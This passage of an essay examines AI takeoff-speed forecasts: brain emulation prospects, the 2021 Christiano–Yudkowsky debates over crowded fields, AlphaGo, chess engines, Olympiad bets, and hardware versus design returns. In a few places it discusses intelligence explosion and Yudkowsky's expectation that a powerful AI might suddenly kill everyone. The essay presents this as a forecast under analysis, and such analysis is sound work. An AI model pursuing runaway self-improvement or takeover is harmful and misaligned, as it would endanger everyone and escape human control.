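| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 terabytes | 2033 or 2068 |
| Chemicals of the cell's metabolism | 10^25 | 1 million terabytes | 2044 or 2087 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 terabytes | 2111 or 2201 |

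A project with $1 billion could start 11 to 19 years earlier. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that people should be able to emulate a human brain before mid-century if electrophysiological models are detailed enough.

The first two rows differ by a factor of 10,000. If the first working em is of the second kind but simple firing neurons would have been enough, engineers could discover this by removing details and checking whether the em still behaved normally. That could produce Hanson's several factors of ten without anyone understanding the brain. The method stops working when only necessary details remain. Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 FLOP per second would match the brain's abilities is another thousand times lower than the first row, but it assumes that programmers have the right software. To write that software, they would probably need the understanding Yudkowsky was talking about.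 In his book, Hanson assumes that ems' owners can make only a limited set of useful tweaks, because people still understand brains poorly.

### Emulation in 2025 and 2026

The 2008 roadmap identified computing power, along with funding for large scanning facilities, as most likely to hold emulation back. Processing power has since become much less of a problem. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips has about a hundred times the speed in the table's first row but, at 80 gigabytes a chip, only just enough memory. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) concludes that memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than raw speed does. It estimates that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10^14 FLOP per second, which a single modern chip can supply, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would require four to seven of the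 largest such chips.

They consider the lack of data a more fundamental limit. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers published a map of their connections in 1986, but forty years later models of the worm reproduce only some of its behaviours. With so few neurons, computing power can't be the obstacle. The map shows which neurons are linked but leaves out much of what each one does, and nobody has recorded more than about half of them at once. Researchers also don't know which biological details a faithful copy needs. More chips won't supply this missing knowledge, though it concerns cells and wiring and so isn't quite the kind of insight Yudkowsky meant.

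Fruit flies show the same problem on a larger scale. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain. The full dataset also covers the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body. People soon connected the simulated fly to video games, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of these demonstrations don't show a working loop from the senses to movement. The fly in his title had learned a single song in a rhythm game, made little use of what it saw, and couldn't play other songs. The map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay, so programmers have to guess or fit these values.

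In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walks and grooms itself, with a model of about 139,000 neurons controlling its simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the fly can't form memories because the model has no rules for changing its connections. A brain emulation with that limitation would be no use as a researcher.

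Lifelike movement is weak evidence that an emulation works. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained a separate neural network to turn the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically. Hanson's test for the first em was that you could talk to it and it seemed sane. Language models can now hold a conversation without copying anyone's brain, so an emulation project would need stricter tests, such as whether the em remembers things that only the scanned person knew.

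Mapping a human brain is also still far off. The largest piece imaged in enough detail is about a cubic millimetre and contains some 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked only 104. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the checking at more than 3.5 hours per neuron, or roughly 300 billion hours for a whole brain. Better software is quickly reducing this work. For a mouse brain, Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for checking by people. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, AI had cut the cost of checking small volumes of mammal brain to about the cost of imaging them.

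The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that emulating a human brain is probably a few decades away. If chips keep improving until then, the first em could arrive with a large hardware overhang, whereas in Hanson's scenario it runs on hardware that people can barely afford. Hanson also assumed that ems would come well before other kinds of AI reached human ability. Other AI now seems more likely to reach it first and do much of the work of making ems, although people or machines will still have to slice and scan the brain.

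## The 2021 dialogues between Christiano and Yudkowsky

By 2021, few people in the debate still expected brain emulations to come first. Language models were improving as developers spent more on compute, and the debate was now about whether AI would keep improving this way until it transformed the economy. Christiano had argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that it probably would. He predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

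In a comment on one of the later dialogues, Christiano gave about a 30% chance that world output would double in one year without first doubling over four years, and 10–20% to something as abrupt as Yudkowsky imagined. He had meant the earlier four-year doubling as a test to separate slow takeoffs from anything faster than history had seen. Another commenter pointed out that one dataset contains two comparable jumps, around the time people began farming. Christiano accepted the correction, though he doubted the dataset's numbers.

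### Worse versions come first

Christiano's basic argument is that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will have a slightly worse one that is already worth a great deal. Suppose a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano reasoned that six months earlier, somebody could have raised $5 billion to train a weaker AI that would still transform the world, and would then have had "6 months of absurd profits". Investors who expect those profits won't wait for the better version, so the economy should start to change before the most powerful AI exists.

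Christiano applied similar reasoning to self-improvement in a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky. He guessed that the time an AI would need to go through an intelligence explosion without human help would halve each year. At that rate, an AI that needs two years would arrive about 13 years before one that needs two hours, and the world would look very different by the time the faster one appeared.

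Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that it would clearly come more than two years earlier. He thought GPT-3 would never set off an explosion, however long it ran. Cotra suggested that both men expected the time an AI would need to set off an explosion to fall from infinity to some finite number. Yudkowsky expected that number to be fairly small from the start, while Christiano expected it to start large and keep falling.

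A week earlier, in the exchange that opens Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky had gone through the 2018 essay section by section. He argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 key insights need not have 95% of the ability of one with all 20, let alone 95% of its effect on the world. He asked where he could find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. Amazon isn't a very good example, because a large shop can attract sellers and customers from a smaller one with similar technology, and so become far more valuable without any jump in the technology.

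Yudkowsky also objected to measuring takeoff by world output. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until a powerful AI suddenly killed everyone, partly because regulators and slow-moving companies would keep weaker AI from having much effect. A better way to design vaccines, for example, doesn't help much if approval takes years. Cotra and Christiano replied that chip design, manufacturing and shipping face fewer such barriers. Still, Christiano's test depends on how fast people adopt AI as well as how fast AI improves. If output didn't double over four years beforehand, that alone wouldn't show that a missing insight had been holding AI back.

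### Why a crowded field should leave few large gains

Christiano relies on two general claims about technology. If something is obviously worth a lot of money, many people will work on it. When many people work on something, most progress comes in small steps.

Suppose one clever change could halve the cost of training an AI. If only a few hobbyists are interested, they might miss it for a decade. If a training run costs $1 billion, the change saves $500 million each time, so companies will pay many people to look for it. They will tend to find the large, easy gains early. Later improvements will be smaller or harder to find, and when there are hundreds a year, one lucky discovery won't change the total much. Christiano also thought that new methods usually start out worse than the ones they eventually replace. In a big field, people notice and invest in a new method before it takes the lead.

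Spending matters because a small field can advance suddenly just by getting more money. A large laboratory that takes over a problem from a lone programmer can multiply the effort a hundredfold within a year or two, but an industry that already spends trillions can't grow that fast. Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research in 2021, and he expected the total to reach trillions before AI took over its own development. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

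Compute also limits how far a good idea can take a small team. Christiano guessed that a year of software progress was worth about as much as doubling the hardware. If so, a team that is a year ahead in its methods still needs half as much hardware as its rivals to keep up. Yudkowsky suggested that doubling the hardware might bring advanced AI forward by only about three months. A one-year lead in software would then be worth 16 times the hardware, and a small team could beat one with far more hardware. He expected software to matter even more as AI approached human ability. These were quick guesses in a chatroom, but they show that the two men would have had to measure how much hardware a year of software progress is worth.

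Yudkowsky's main objection was that the money might go to the wrong approaches. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something people could discover but few believe exists. The Wright brothers got little of the world's spending on transport, and the first reactor got little of its military spending. Yudkowsky argued that trillions could similarly go into AI while a small group worked on the approach that turned out to matter. Christiano replied that the Wright brothers' plane needed years of improvement before it was useful, and by then many others were working on planes. He accepted that the atomic bomb was closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, but said that it took years and tens of billions of dollars, and that the country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

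A commenter on the conversation between Christiano and Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's theory could fit any outcome. If a small group made a huge leap using a new "Technology X", a defender of the theory could always say afterwards that AI was crowded but Technology X was not.

Christiano partly avoids this problem because he said in advance how crowded he expected the field to be. He thought any work leading directly to transformative AI would attract far more investment than language models did in 2021. If a clever idea from a neglected area produced a big commercial application in a field with nearly that much investment, he said, even that one case would seriously challenge his view. A surprise in a small field would count for much less.

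### AlphaGo and chess

Yudkowsky often cited AlphaGo as a jump that people like Christiano should not have expected. Christiano compared it with a trend from a report written before AlphaGo existed. From 1980, Go programs had improved by about one "stone" a year, a unit based on the handicaps Go players give each other. One stone was worth roughly 200 points on the Elo rating scale, and a player with that advantage should score about 76%.

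By DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 rating points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier pace, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five. Some of the lead came from using more computing power during games, and ratings based on a program's games against its own earlier versions tend to exaggerate differences at the top. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind was about five years ahead of the trend. He then redid the calculation and settled on about ten, which he agreed was a lot more.

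Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump mainly to earlier neglect of computer Go. Individuals and small groups had written the previous programs, whereas DeepMind had a full team and Google's chips. He did not think anyone could make such a leap in a field that was already spending trillions. But in his first estimate, extra compute explained only about three of the seven to ten stones by which DeepMind beat the trend, and the rest came from better methods and more engineering. AlphaGo therefore isn't a good example of progress driven mainly by hardware.

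Yudkowsky suspected that people were finding the trend only in hindsight. He didn't remember anyone in the field saying, a year before AlphaGo, that programs were about to beat top professionals. Shortly before AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, expert forecasters gave it a 20% chance of winning, and Yudkowsky had not disagreed. DeepMind's spending helps explain the jump, but outsiders would have needed to know about it beforehand to predict the result.

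Chess was a fairer test of the crowded-field argument because many people had worked on chess programs for decades. Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky expected a visible jump on a graph of chess strength when programs began using neural networks to judge positions. Yudkowsky guessed that the graph would show jumps for Deep Blue and for DeepMind's programs, but he had no strong opinion. Christiano found a record of chess ratings by year, but it ended with the first version of the new method, so he didn't know the full effect either.

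Stockfish, a free chess program already among the strongest in the world, adopted a small neural network in August 2020. It gained roughly 80 to 90 Elo points in its developers' tests, perhaps two years of its usual progress. The gain was noticeable but far smaller than the one in Go, as Christiano would have predicted for a crowded field.

### How big an insight the transformer was

Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would show up as a jump on graphs of how AI improves with size. Christiano thought it would not. He estimated that the transformer was only about three times as efficient at modelling language as the best version of an older design, the LSTM. If a year of software progress is equivalent to doubling the hardware, as he guessed, that gain amounted to about 19 months of software progress. He also thought the transformer's effect was hard to spot on a graph of translation quality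 over time.

Yudkowsky was sceptical of the threefold figure, but his main point was that a discovery can be necessary without showing up on a graph. His example was an early method for training networks with many layers, which may not have improved results much when it appeared. He believed it had led people to ask what makes a network trainable, and that nobody could reproduce modern results without the ideas that followed. Christiano doubted that the method had been so important. They agreed that nobody could have known from a description alone how much the transformer would matter.

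They then tried to say in advance which changes would count as big. Christiano listed several possible new designs, and Yudkowsky called some of them big changes even though they might improve performance only a little. Christiano pointed out that by this standard the field was already making more than one big change a year. They had been using "big" to mean both how different a design is and how much it helps.

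Yudkowsky expected that a language model would need at least one major change in design before it seemed to understand what was going on. Christiano thought more layers, and perhaps a different training objective, would be enough. Leading models have since far surpassed GPT-3 while still using transformers, which favours Christiano on design. But developers also added trial-and-error training on problems with checkable answers. Christiano had allowed for a change of this kind, and it is hard to say whether it counts as the major change Yudkowsky thought necessary.

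A smooth graph may also fail to show which abilities will appear. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), estimated that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend on a standard text-prediction test. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that GPT-3 mattered because it could learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, and asked who had predicted that from the graph. Christiano offered to predict scores on particular tasks, or the money people would pay for AI, instead of results on this one test. That would answer Branwen's objection only for abilities people already measure.

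### EfficientZero

In November 2021, Yudkowsky found a result that he thought would, if true, be "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of modern AI. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames each, about two hours of play. DeepMind's earlier program MuZero had used 200 million, though it reached higher scores. If the two had been equally good, this would have been a 2,000-fold improvement in data efficiency.

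EfficientZero's scores were about 2.7 times those of the previous best method given the same amount of play. Yudkowsky said this was the wrong comparison and wanted to know how much more play the older method would need to reach the same scores. Branwen estimated about four times as much as a more efficient version of MuZero had used.

Christiano thought the gain might be somewhat larger, but a fourfold improvement did not trouble him. He guessed the field had improved fourfold and then twofold in the two previous years. MuZero had not been the best program at learning from so little play, because DeepMind had designed it for other purposes. A small academic group had done better with a program that learned to predict more of what would happen next. EfficientZero combined this kind of prediction with MuZero's ability to plan ahead, and Christiano thought even a simple combination of the two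 would have beaten the record.

He also said he would have changed his mind if a new team had made big progress after DeepMind had put as much work into the same problem and failed, because he would have given the new team only a 10–20% chance. He would have been even more surprised if the method had turned out to be crucial for useful robots, since much larger and better-funded teams were working on those.

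Holden Karnofsky asked why the argument had continued after the estimate fell to fourfold. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have paused there, and that a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary progress in software. DeepMind then published similar work, which made it less likely that outsiders had overtaken it. Yudkowsky told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point", meaning the evidence had favoured Christiano's forecast over his own. But he added that even a jerky process looks smooth most of the time. He expected Christiano to win small points most weeks, and he expected to win back more himself once every year or two.

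Yudkowsky's answers to Karnofsky also showed how his view of hardware had changed since 2008. He still thought it possible that a few people with $1–10 million a year could overtake laboratories spending more than $1 billion, but he no longer thought this the most likely path, because too many recent results had come from huge amounts of compute. He now imagined a new technique that looked like a 20% improvement but let a large system keep learning as it ran, which it could not do before. In this scenario, an insight starts the takeoff, but the company that uses it already has the hardware.

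### Bensinger's challenge

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, raised a more basic objection to Christiano's use of history. He argued that whether an algorithm can reason with little compute is a fact about the world, and he questioned how a record of small innovations could rule such an algorithm out.

The commenter who proposed Technology X made a similar argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. If physics allowed such a machine to destroy the world, the economy could still have developed much as ours did. People in that world would be foolish to call the collider safe because it cost only a small share of world output, and would need to study the physics instead.

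Counting past inventions cannot rule out such an algorithm, just as it cannot settle whether someone can build a cheap fusion reactor or a much better solar panel. The best reply is that Christiano was estimating a probability. People have tried to improve many technologies, and in well-funded fields they have rarely found one idea that beat everything else by a huge margin. He saw no good reason to expect AI to be an exception. Nuclear weapons were different because people could explain in advance why a chain reaction would release so much energy.

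An algorithm that needs little compute could also exist without causing a sudden takeoff if, as Greenblatt argued against Byrnes, people find an inefficient version first. Christiano's forecast depends partly on the order in which people find algorithms, which Bensinger's challenge doesn't address because it is about which algorithms are possible.

A record of small innovations can justify betting against a breakthrough this year and still leave a good chance of one eventually. Suppose a field has produced 50 important innovations and none was enormous. If you began by treating every frequency of enormous innovations from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the chance that the next innovation is enormous would be 1 in 52, or about 2%, but the chance of at least one among the next 50 would be almost 50%. The record would also be less useful if the algorithm worked only above some level of ability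 that no AI had yet reached, as Yudkowsky suspected.

### Why they struggled to agree on a bet

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including the value of language models in two, five or ten years, test scores, robotics, wages and the price of compute. He was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept saying events had surprised people like Christiano without predicting what would surprise them next. Yudkowsky replied that for most questions about the next few years he would extend the current trend, as Christiano would. He expected some trends to break upward but didn't know which. For a bet to be fair to him, it would have had to cover many trends, and they never settled on the terms.

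Their most important disagreement was even harder to bet on, because Yudkowsky expected the decisive evidence for his side to arrive too late for him to collect. Christiano could win before the end of the world if economic output doubled over four years.

Yudkowsky and Christiano each named evidence that would favour the other's view. Yudkowsky thought that if single projects to build general AI cost more than $50 billion, outsiders should start to lean towards Christiano's view. He thought spending of $10 trillion was perhaps 20 times more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano said that slow growth in AI spending would count for Yudkowsky, as would a design change that helped as much as making a model ten times larger, if the task looked economically valuable. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres. The plan was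 for many models instead of one, but spending has clearly gone the way Christiano expected.

Christiano's predictions about chips were less accurate. In 2021 he predicted that competitors would erode Nvidia's large markup and that its shares would fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI, such as the chipmaker TSMC. Instead, Nvidia's shares far outperformed TSMC's, and it became the world's most valuable company. One firm can evidently keep a large lead for years even when many rich companies want to compete with it.

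### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a real test in the comments on their first conversation, where they discussed when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In this yearly contest, the best high-school students write proofs for six very hard problems. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all if an AI won gold in 2024. Christiano put the chance at about 1% for 2024 and less than 4% by the end of 2025. After looking at past problems and the scores needed for gold, he raised his 2025 estimate to 8%. Yudkowsky's estimate for the same deadline was at least 16%.

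Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025, with the problem picked in advance by a rule. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the post where Christiano recorded the forecasts, thought the hardest problem was the easier target. The reply was that this might well be right, since a program can sometimes use routine calculation to solve a problem that people find very hard.

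The deadline caused some confusion because both men had spoken of the end of 2025. Under a clarification on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, developers had to build the AI before the contest whose problems it solved.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the announcement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model worked under the same time limits as the students, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind also reached gold level at the contest. Both systems solved five of the six problems and missed the last one. So Yudkowsky's forecast was better on the medal, but neither system solved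 the hardest problem, which Christiano had considered less likely than a gold medal.

Yudkowsky had given the gold medal at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so anyone who had trusted their forecasting equally should now trust Yudkowsky's about twice as much, on this evidence alone. If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1. A single success on an unlikely forecast can therefore outweigh several years without surprises.

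The result is much weaker evidence about hardware and insight, because the two men had bet on when an AI would win gold, not how. Yudkowsky thought theorem-proving programs might lack a key technique, as Go programs once had. Christiano expected large gains from spending more and fixing obvious weaknesses, but not enough to win gold so soon. The winning OpenAI model was not a specialised theorem prover. Wei credited general methods of training by trial and error, along with more compute while the model was working on a problem. Two companies reached the same level at the same contest, which fits a crowded field better than a secret known to one team. Separating the causes would require testing 2021 methods with 2025 amounts of compute, and 2025 methods with 2021 amounts.

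## What extra hardware and better design each buy

Chess programmers have compared the effects of hardware and design by running new programs on slow machines and giving old programs extra computing power. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) includes chess in its evidence on how much each contributes to ability. Much of its other evidence comes from human evolution, which nobody can rerun.

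### Four ways to spend computing power

A project with spare computing power can run more minds, run the same mind faster, or make it larger. It can also look for a better design. Yudkowsky wanted a return curve for each of these options, a formula for how much thinking ability each extra unit of investment adds. He wanted the curves to be exact enough for historical facts to prove some of them wrong.

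His own ranking was "quantity < (size, speed) < quality", meaning that extra minds help least and better-designed minds help most. He therefore expected Hanson's forecasts for an economy of emulations to be far too low, because they counted only the extra minds. After reading a draft, Hanson replied that every model leaves out important factors and that he hadn't meant to call the ones he omitted negligible.

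The shape of the curves determines whether improvements compound. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much work as the last, an AI that reinvests its gains soon stalls. Yudkowsky called this an "intelligence fizzle". If returns resemble those of the world economy, growth stays exponential and many AIs share in it. He reserved "intelligence explosion" for much higher returns that an AI can reinvest quickly.

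He suggested that people write down their views as curves and say which facts would refute them. Somebody could then combine the surviving curves in one model. He hoped for rough yes-or-no answers to a few questions. He also thought history ruled out most simple curves that don't end in an explosion, but he didn't draw the curves himself, so this conclusion rests on informal arguments.

### Brain size

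A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and roughly three times what you would expect in a primate of our size. Yudkowsky argued that this modest difference counts against theories in which steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware. The difference does rule out the claim that human intelligence needed a brain a hundred times larger, but it can't rule out a milder theory in which each doubling of the brain adds the same amount of intelligence. Nobody has a unit for intelligence, so the gap between chimpanzees and humans might be two such steps.

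It also doesn't show what a larger brain would achieve on its own, because the wiring changed too. Yudkowsky thought the wiring mattered more. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so if a scaled-up ape brain were enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner.

Yudkowsky's more original argument starts from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking is of little use, the brain should shrink and leave the energy for something else, such as the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky concluded that better wiring had made extra neurons more valuable, much as people may spend more on lighting after it becomes cheaper. In *New report*, a post announcing the work, he stressed that this argument does not establish how much intelligence a larger brain adds.

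A simple model shows when the argument works. Let *n* be the size of the brain, *a* the efficiency of its wiring, *v* the value of thinking for survival, and *c* the food each unit of brain needs. Evolution should tend towards the brain size that maximizes *v* · *f*(*an*) − *cn*, where *f* is the return curve.

| Return curve *f*(*x*) | Best brain size | If wiring becomes four times as efficient | If thinking becomes four times as valuable |
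|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* | *av*²/4*c*² | 4 times as large | 16 times as large |
| log *x* | *v*/*c* | Unchanged | 4 times as large |
| 1 − 1/*x* | √(*v*/*ac*) | Half as large | Twice as large |

Better wiring alone enlarges the brain only on the square-root curve, which supports Yudkowsky. But the brain grows on all three curves if thinking becomes more valuable, and cutting the effort needed to get food to a quarter has exactly the same effect. Both changes are plausible in animals that began to hunt, cook and compete in larger groups, and Yudkowsky thought selection for intelligence had probably intensified. So growing brains are compatible with logarithmic returns, which he wanted to rule out.

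We also can't tell what a larger brain would do. Bigger heads make childbirth harder, which could explain why human brains stopped evolving to be larger even if more neurons would have helped. Among living people, brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.3, but good childhood nutrition could raise both. Yudkowsky noted that John von Neumann didn't seem to need a brain even twice the usual size. That suggests design matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much further anyone could improve it.

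He estimated the returns on design from the fossil record. Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million more to reach modern humans. If better brains had become much harder to design, he would have expected the later stage to take much longer. Stronger selection could have hidden only some of the difficulty. In a population of 500,000, a mutation that improves survival and reproduction by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 875 generations. Mutations with much smaller benefits usually disappear.

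This is a good argument that improvements to the brain kept giving animals a reproductive advantage, but it doesn't show that each improvement made them much more intelligent. If people compete for mates by being slightly cleverer than their rivals, a tiny gain in intelligence can lead to many more offspring. Yudkowsky acknowledged this possibility but thought the whole record was hard to reconcile with diminishing returns.

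### One human and four chimpanzees

Four chimpanzees together have about as much brain as one human, but they can't do a human's intellectual work. Yudkowsky doubted that any number of chimpanzees could. The comparison is strong evidence that more minds can't always make up for a worse design, but weak evidence that one large brain beats four small ones of the same design, because human and chimpanzee brains differ in design as well as size.

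Yudkowsky used computer science to compare speed with numbers. A fast processor can do the work of ten slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but ten slow ones can't always match it because some steps need the result of an earlier step. So speed is at least as useful as numbers if both cost the same, though how much more useful depends on the task. He also guessed that ten times as many researchers, each with a brain one-fifth the size, would be a net loss, and he admitted to "considerable handwaving".

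Faster thinkers may still have to wait for equipment and experiments. Astronomers schedule every minute on large telescopes, so thinking twice as fast might not speed up their research. Yudkowsky pointed out that most laboratories close overnight, which suggests that equipment isn't what limits them. But cells may still be growing in a closed laboratory, and a faster researcher would have to wait for those too.

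His main example of how badly human groups scale is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a team of more than 50,000 people over the internet. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won after four months, even though the voters together had thousands of times as much brain as he did and played far better than any of them could have alone.

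The game is weaker evidence than it looks. Kasparov was reading the team's public discussions, as Yudkowsky later noted, and most of the voters weren't strong players. A reader of Yudkowsky's announcement also pointed out that someone who joins a team of 5,000 will mostly study moves that others have already considered. A computer program can divide up the possible moves much more efficiently.

Yudkowsky concluded from such losses that humanity applies much less thinking to any scientific problem than its total brainpower suggests. He suspected that a moderately well-funded AI project could buy enough computing power to compete. But if AIs can copy one another's skills and divide work without these losses, extra minds will help them more than they help us. That possibility makes his low ranking of quantity less secure for AI, even if it is right for people.

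### Evolution's aims and human culture

Even if a small change made humans vastly more capable than chimpanzees, AI may not repeat the jump. Christiano argued that chimpanzees' survival had depended very little on doing science, designing technology or accumulating culture. In a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes, he said it would not be surprising if simple changes made them much better at these things, because evolution had little reason to look for those changes. AI companies work directly on abilities that people will pay for, so they should find the easy improvements as they go along.

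One objection is that evolution always selects for survival and reproduction, and human intelligence has been extremely good for both. Christiano answered in *Takeoff speeds* that evolution couldn't favour an ability for its benefits to distant descendants. The benefits of technology also go largely to whole groups, while selection acts mostly on individuals.

A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* agreed that simple changes must have existed, or humans would not have evolved. The analogy with AI depends on whether developers would miss similar changes. They can miss some. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples, although its developers had trained it only to predict text. But once people notice an ability like this, they can start improving it immediately, which evolution cannot do. Christiano's reply therefore weakens the analogy a good deal, provided developers recognise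 which abilities matter.

At Jane Street, Hanson argued that the gap between humans and chimpanzees exists because language let humans accumulate culture. If he was right, a Moon landing shows what very many people learned over thousands of years, and is much weaker evidence of what one improved brain can do. Yudkowsky answered that culture needs a suitable brain. He thought chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain for a million years. This is plausible, but it means that humans needed both the brain and the culture, and doesn't tell us how much of the gap to credit to each.

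Yudkowsky answered the argument that humans could make this gain only once. He said we may have realised just 1% of what is possible, because we can't copy a complete skill from one head to another. He replied to the objection that the first 1% might bring most of the benefit by noting that the printing press had seemed to bring large gains long after writing. AIs can already copy skills by copying a trained network. That could give them a further advantage over humans, but we can't use chimpanzees to estimate its size.

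In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the whole comparison between evolution and AI training. He disputes the argument that because evolution slowly built brains that learned much faster than evolution could, AI training may create something inside a model that improves much faster than the training itself. He responds that before culture, most of what an animal learned was lost when it died, whereas AI developers can save what a model learns and so have no such waste to eliminate.

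### Chess on old and new machines

Chess avoids many of these problems because people can change the hardware and the program separately. Yudkowsky noted that each doubling of computing power lets a program search a similar amount further ahead, which seems to raise its Elo rating by a roughly constant amount, though he didn't say how many points.

The usual rule of thumb is that doubling a chess program's computing speed adds about 70 Elo points, enough to raise its expected score against its slower self from 50% to 60%. But in a discussion under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a researcher who had tested this reported that the gain fell from about 300 points per doubling on very slow machines to about 30 after ten doublings. Part of the decline may occur because programs draw more often as they get closer to perfect play.

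Whether returns look strong or weak also depends on the unit. Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds by ten, counting a draw as half a win. At 70 points per doubling, ten times the computing power adds about 230 points, which is a small increase for a program rated 3,000 but raises its odds in a game with the original program from even to nearly four to one. People who expect a fizzle and people who expect an explosion could therefore both cite the same result. Neither unit measures how much better a larger AI would be at AI research.

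To show the gains from better programs, Yudkowsky compared Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, with Deep Rybka 3 on an ordinary desktop. He gave Deep Blue a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second and Rybka a rating of 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Both figures understate the hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* notes that Deep Blue also had 480 special chess chips. The 2.4 billion is the clock speed of the desktop's processor, which had four cores and could do several operations per tick. His conclusion that better programs improved play still holds, because Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, roughly 20 times as many as the much stronger Stockfish could manage on a good desktop in 2013.

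Tests published in 2020 and 2021 give better numbers. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports an experiment that slowed down the chess program Stockfish 8 to imitate older computers. The program reached Kasparov's level, about 2,850 points, at the speed of a 100 MHz home computer from 1994. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology to forecast AI, the best program's rating did not pass the best human's until 2006. So for about twelve years, people owned computers that could have played at world-champion level with a better program. In chess, at least, Yudkowsky was right that existing desktops could do far more than they did.

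But people in 1994 would have had trouble finding that program, because Stockfish's developers improved it by running enormous numbers of test games on much faster computers. Its advantage over older programs also shrinks on the slowest machines, and chess programs that rely on large neural networks may not fit in an old computer's memory.

The opposite test gives an old program more computing power. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times as fast at chess. On equal hardware, the old program needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the new one. Hardware brought three doublings of computing power, and software the equivalent of five.

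Hardware accounts for 23–33% of the progress in rating, less than the 30–50% the post gives. Running the old program on eight times the hardware added 189 points. The post divides this by the gap between the two programs on equal hardware, which is 379 or 631 points depending on the rating method. That gap measures only the gain from software, so total progress is the gap plus the 189 points from hardware. All the games allowed at most 30 seconds of thinking time, so the result might differ in longer games.

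Christiano, who had offered a prize of up to $10,000 for such experiments, warned that "better software" includes both changes that improve a program on any machine and changes that only help it use a bigger one. The test counts both kinds, because Stockfish 3 was not designed for 32 times the computing power. Stockfish 13 also contains a small neural network trained on other computers, so some of its software gain came from hardware used earlier. An attempt to go back further, with a 1990s program called Rebel 6, didn't measure the gap because Stockfish won all 1,000 games.

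Software can improve greatly without large insights. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best programs' ratings from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years. Chess therefore supports Yudkowsky on the value of better design, but it fits Hanson's and Christiano's view that people find better designs through many small improvements.

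It's less clear how far chess can stand in for AI in general. One commenter on Christiano's prize thought chess was a biased choice because picking a field with a long history of slow, steady progress leaves out fields where one huge breakthrough produced most of the gains. Another doubted that people could learn much about AI from the experiment unless it dealt with neural networks. Christiano replied that similar returns to research in several fields would still be some evidence about neural networks. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* raises the possibility that hardware drove most progress in board games while algorithms will drive progress in general AI. The Stockfish results count against the claim about board games, at least for recent chess.

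### The missing curves

Nobody has measured how a brain's abilities change with size while its wiring stays the same. AI developers can enlarge a neural network without changing its design, and scaling laws describe how its errors fall as it grows. But researchers can't convert a drop in text-prediction errors directly into a rate of scientific discovery.

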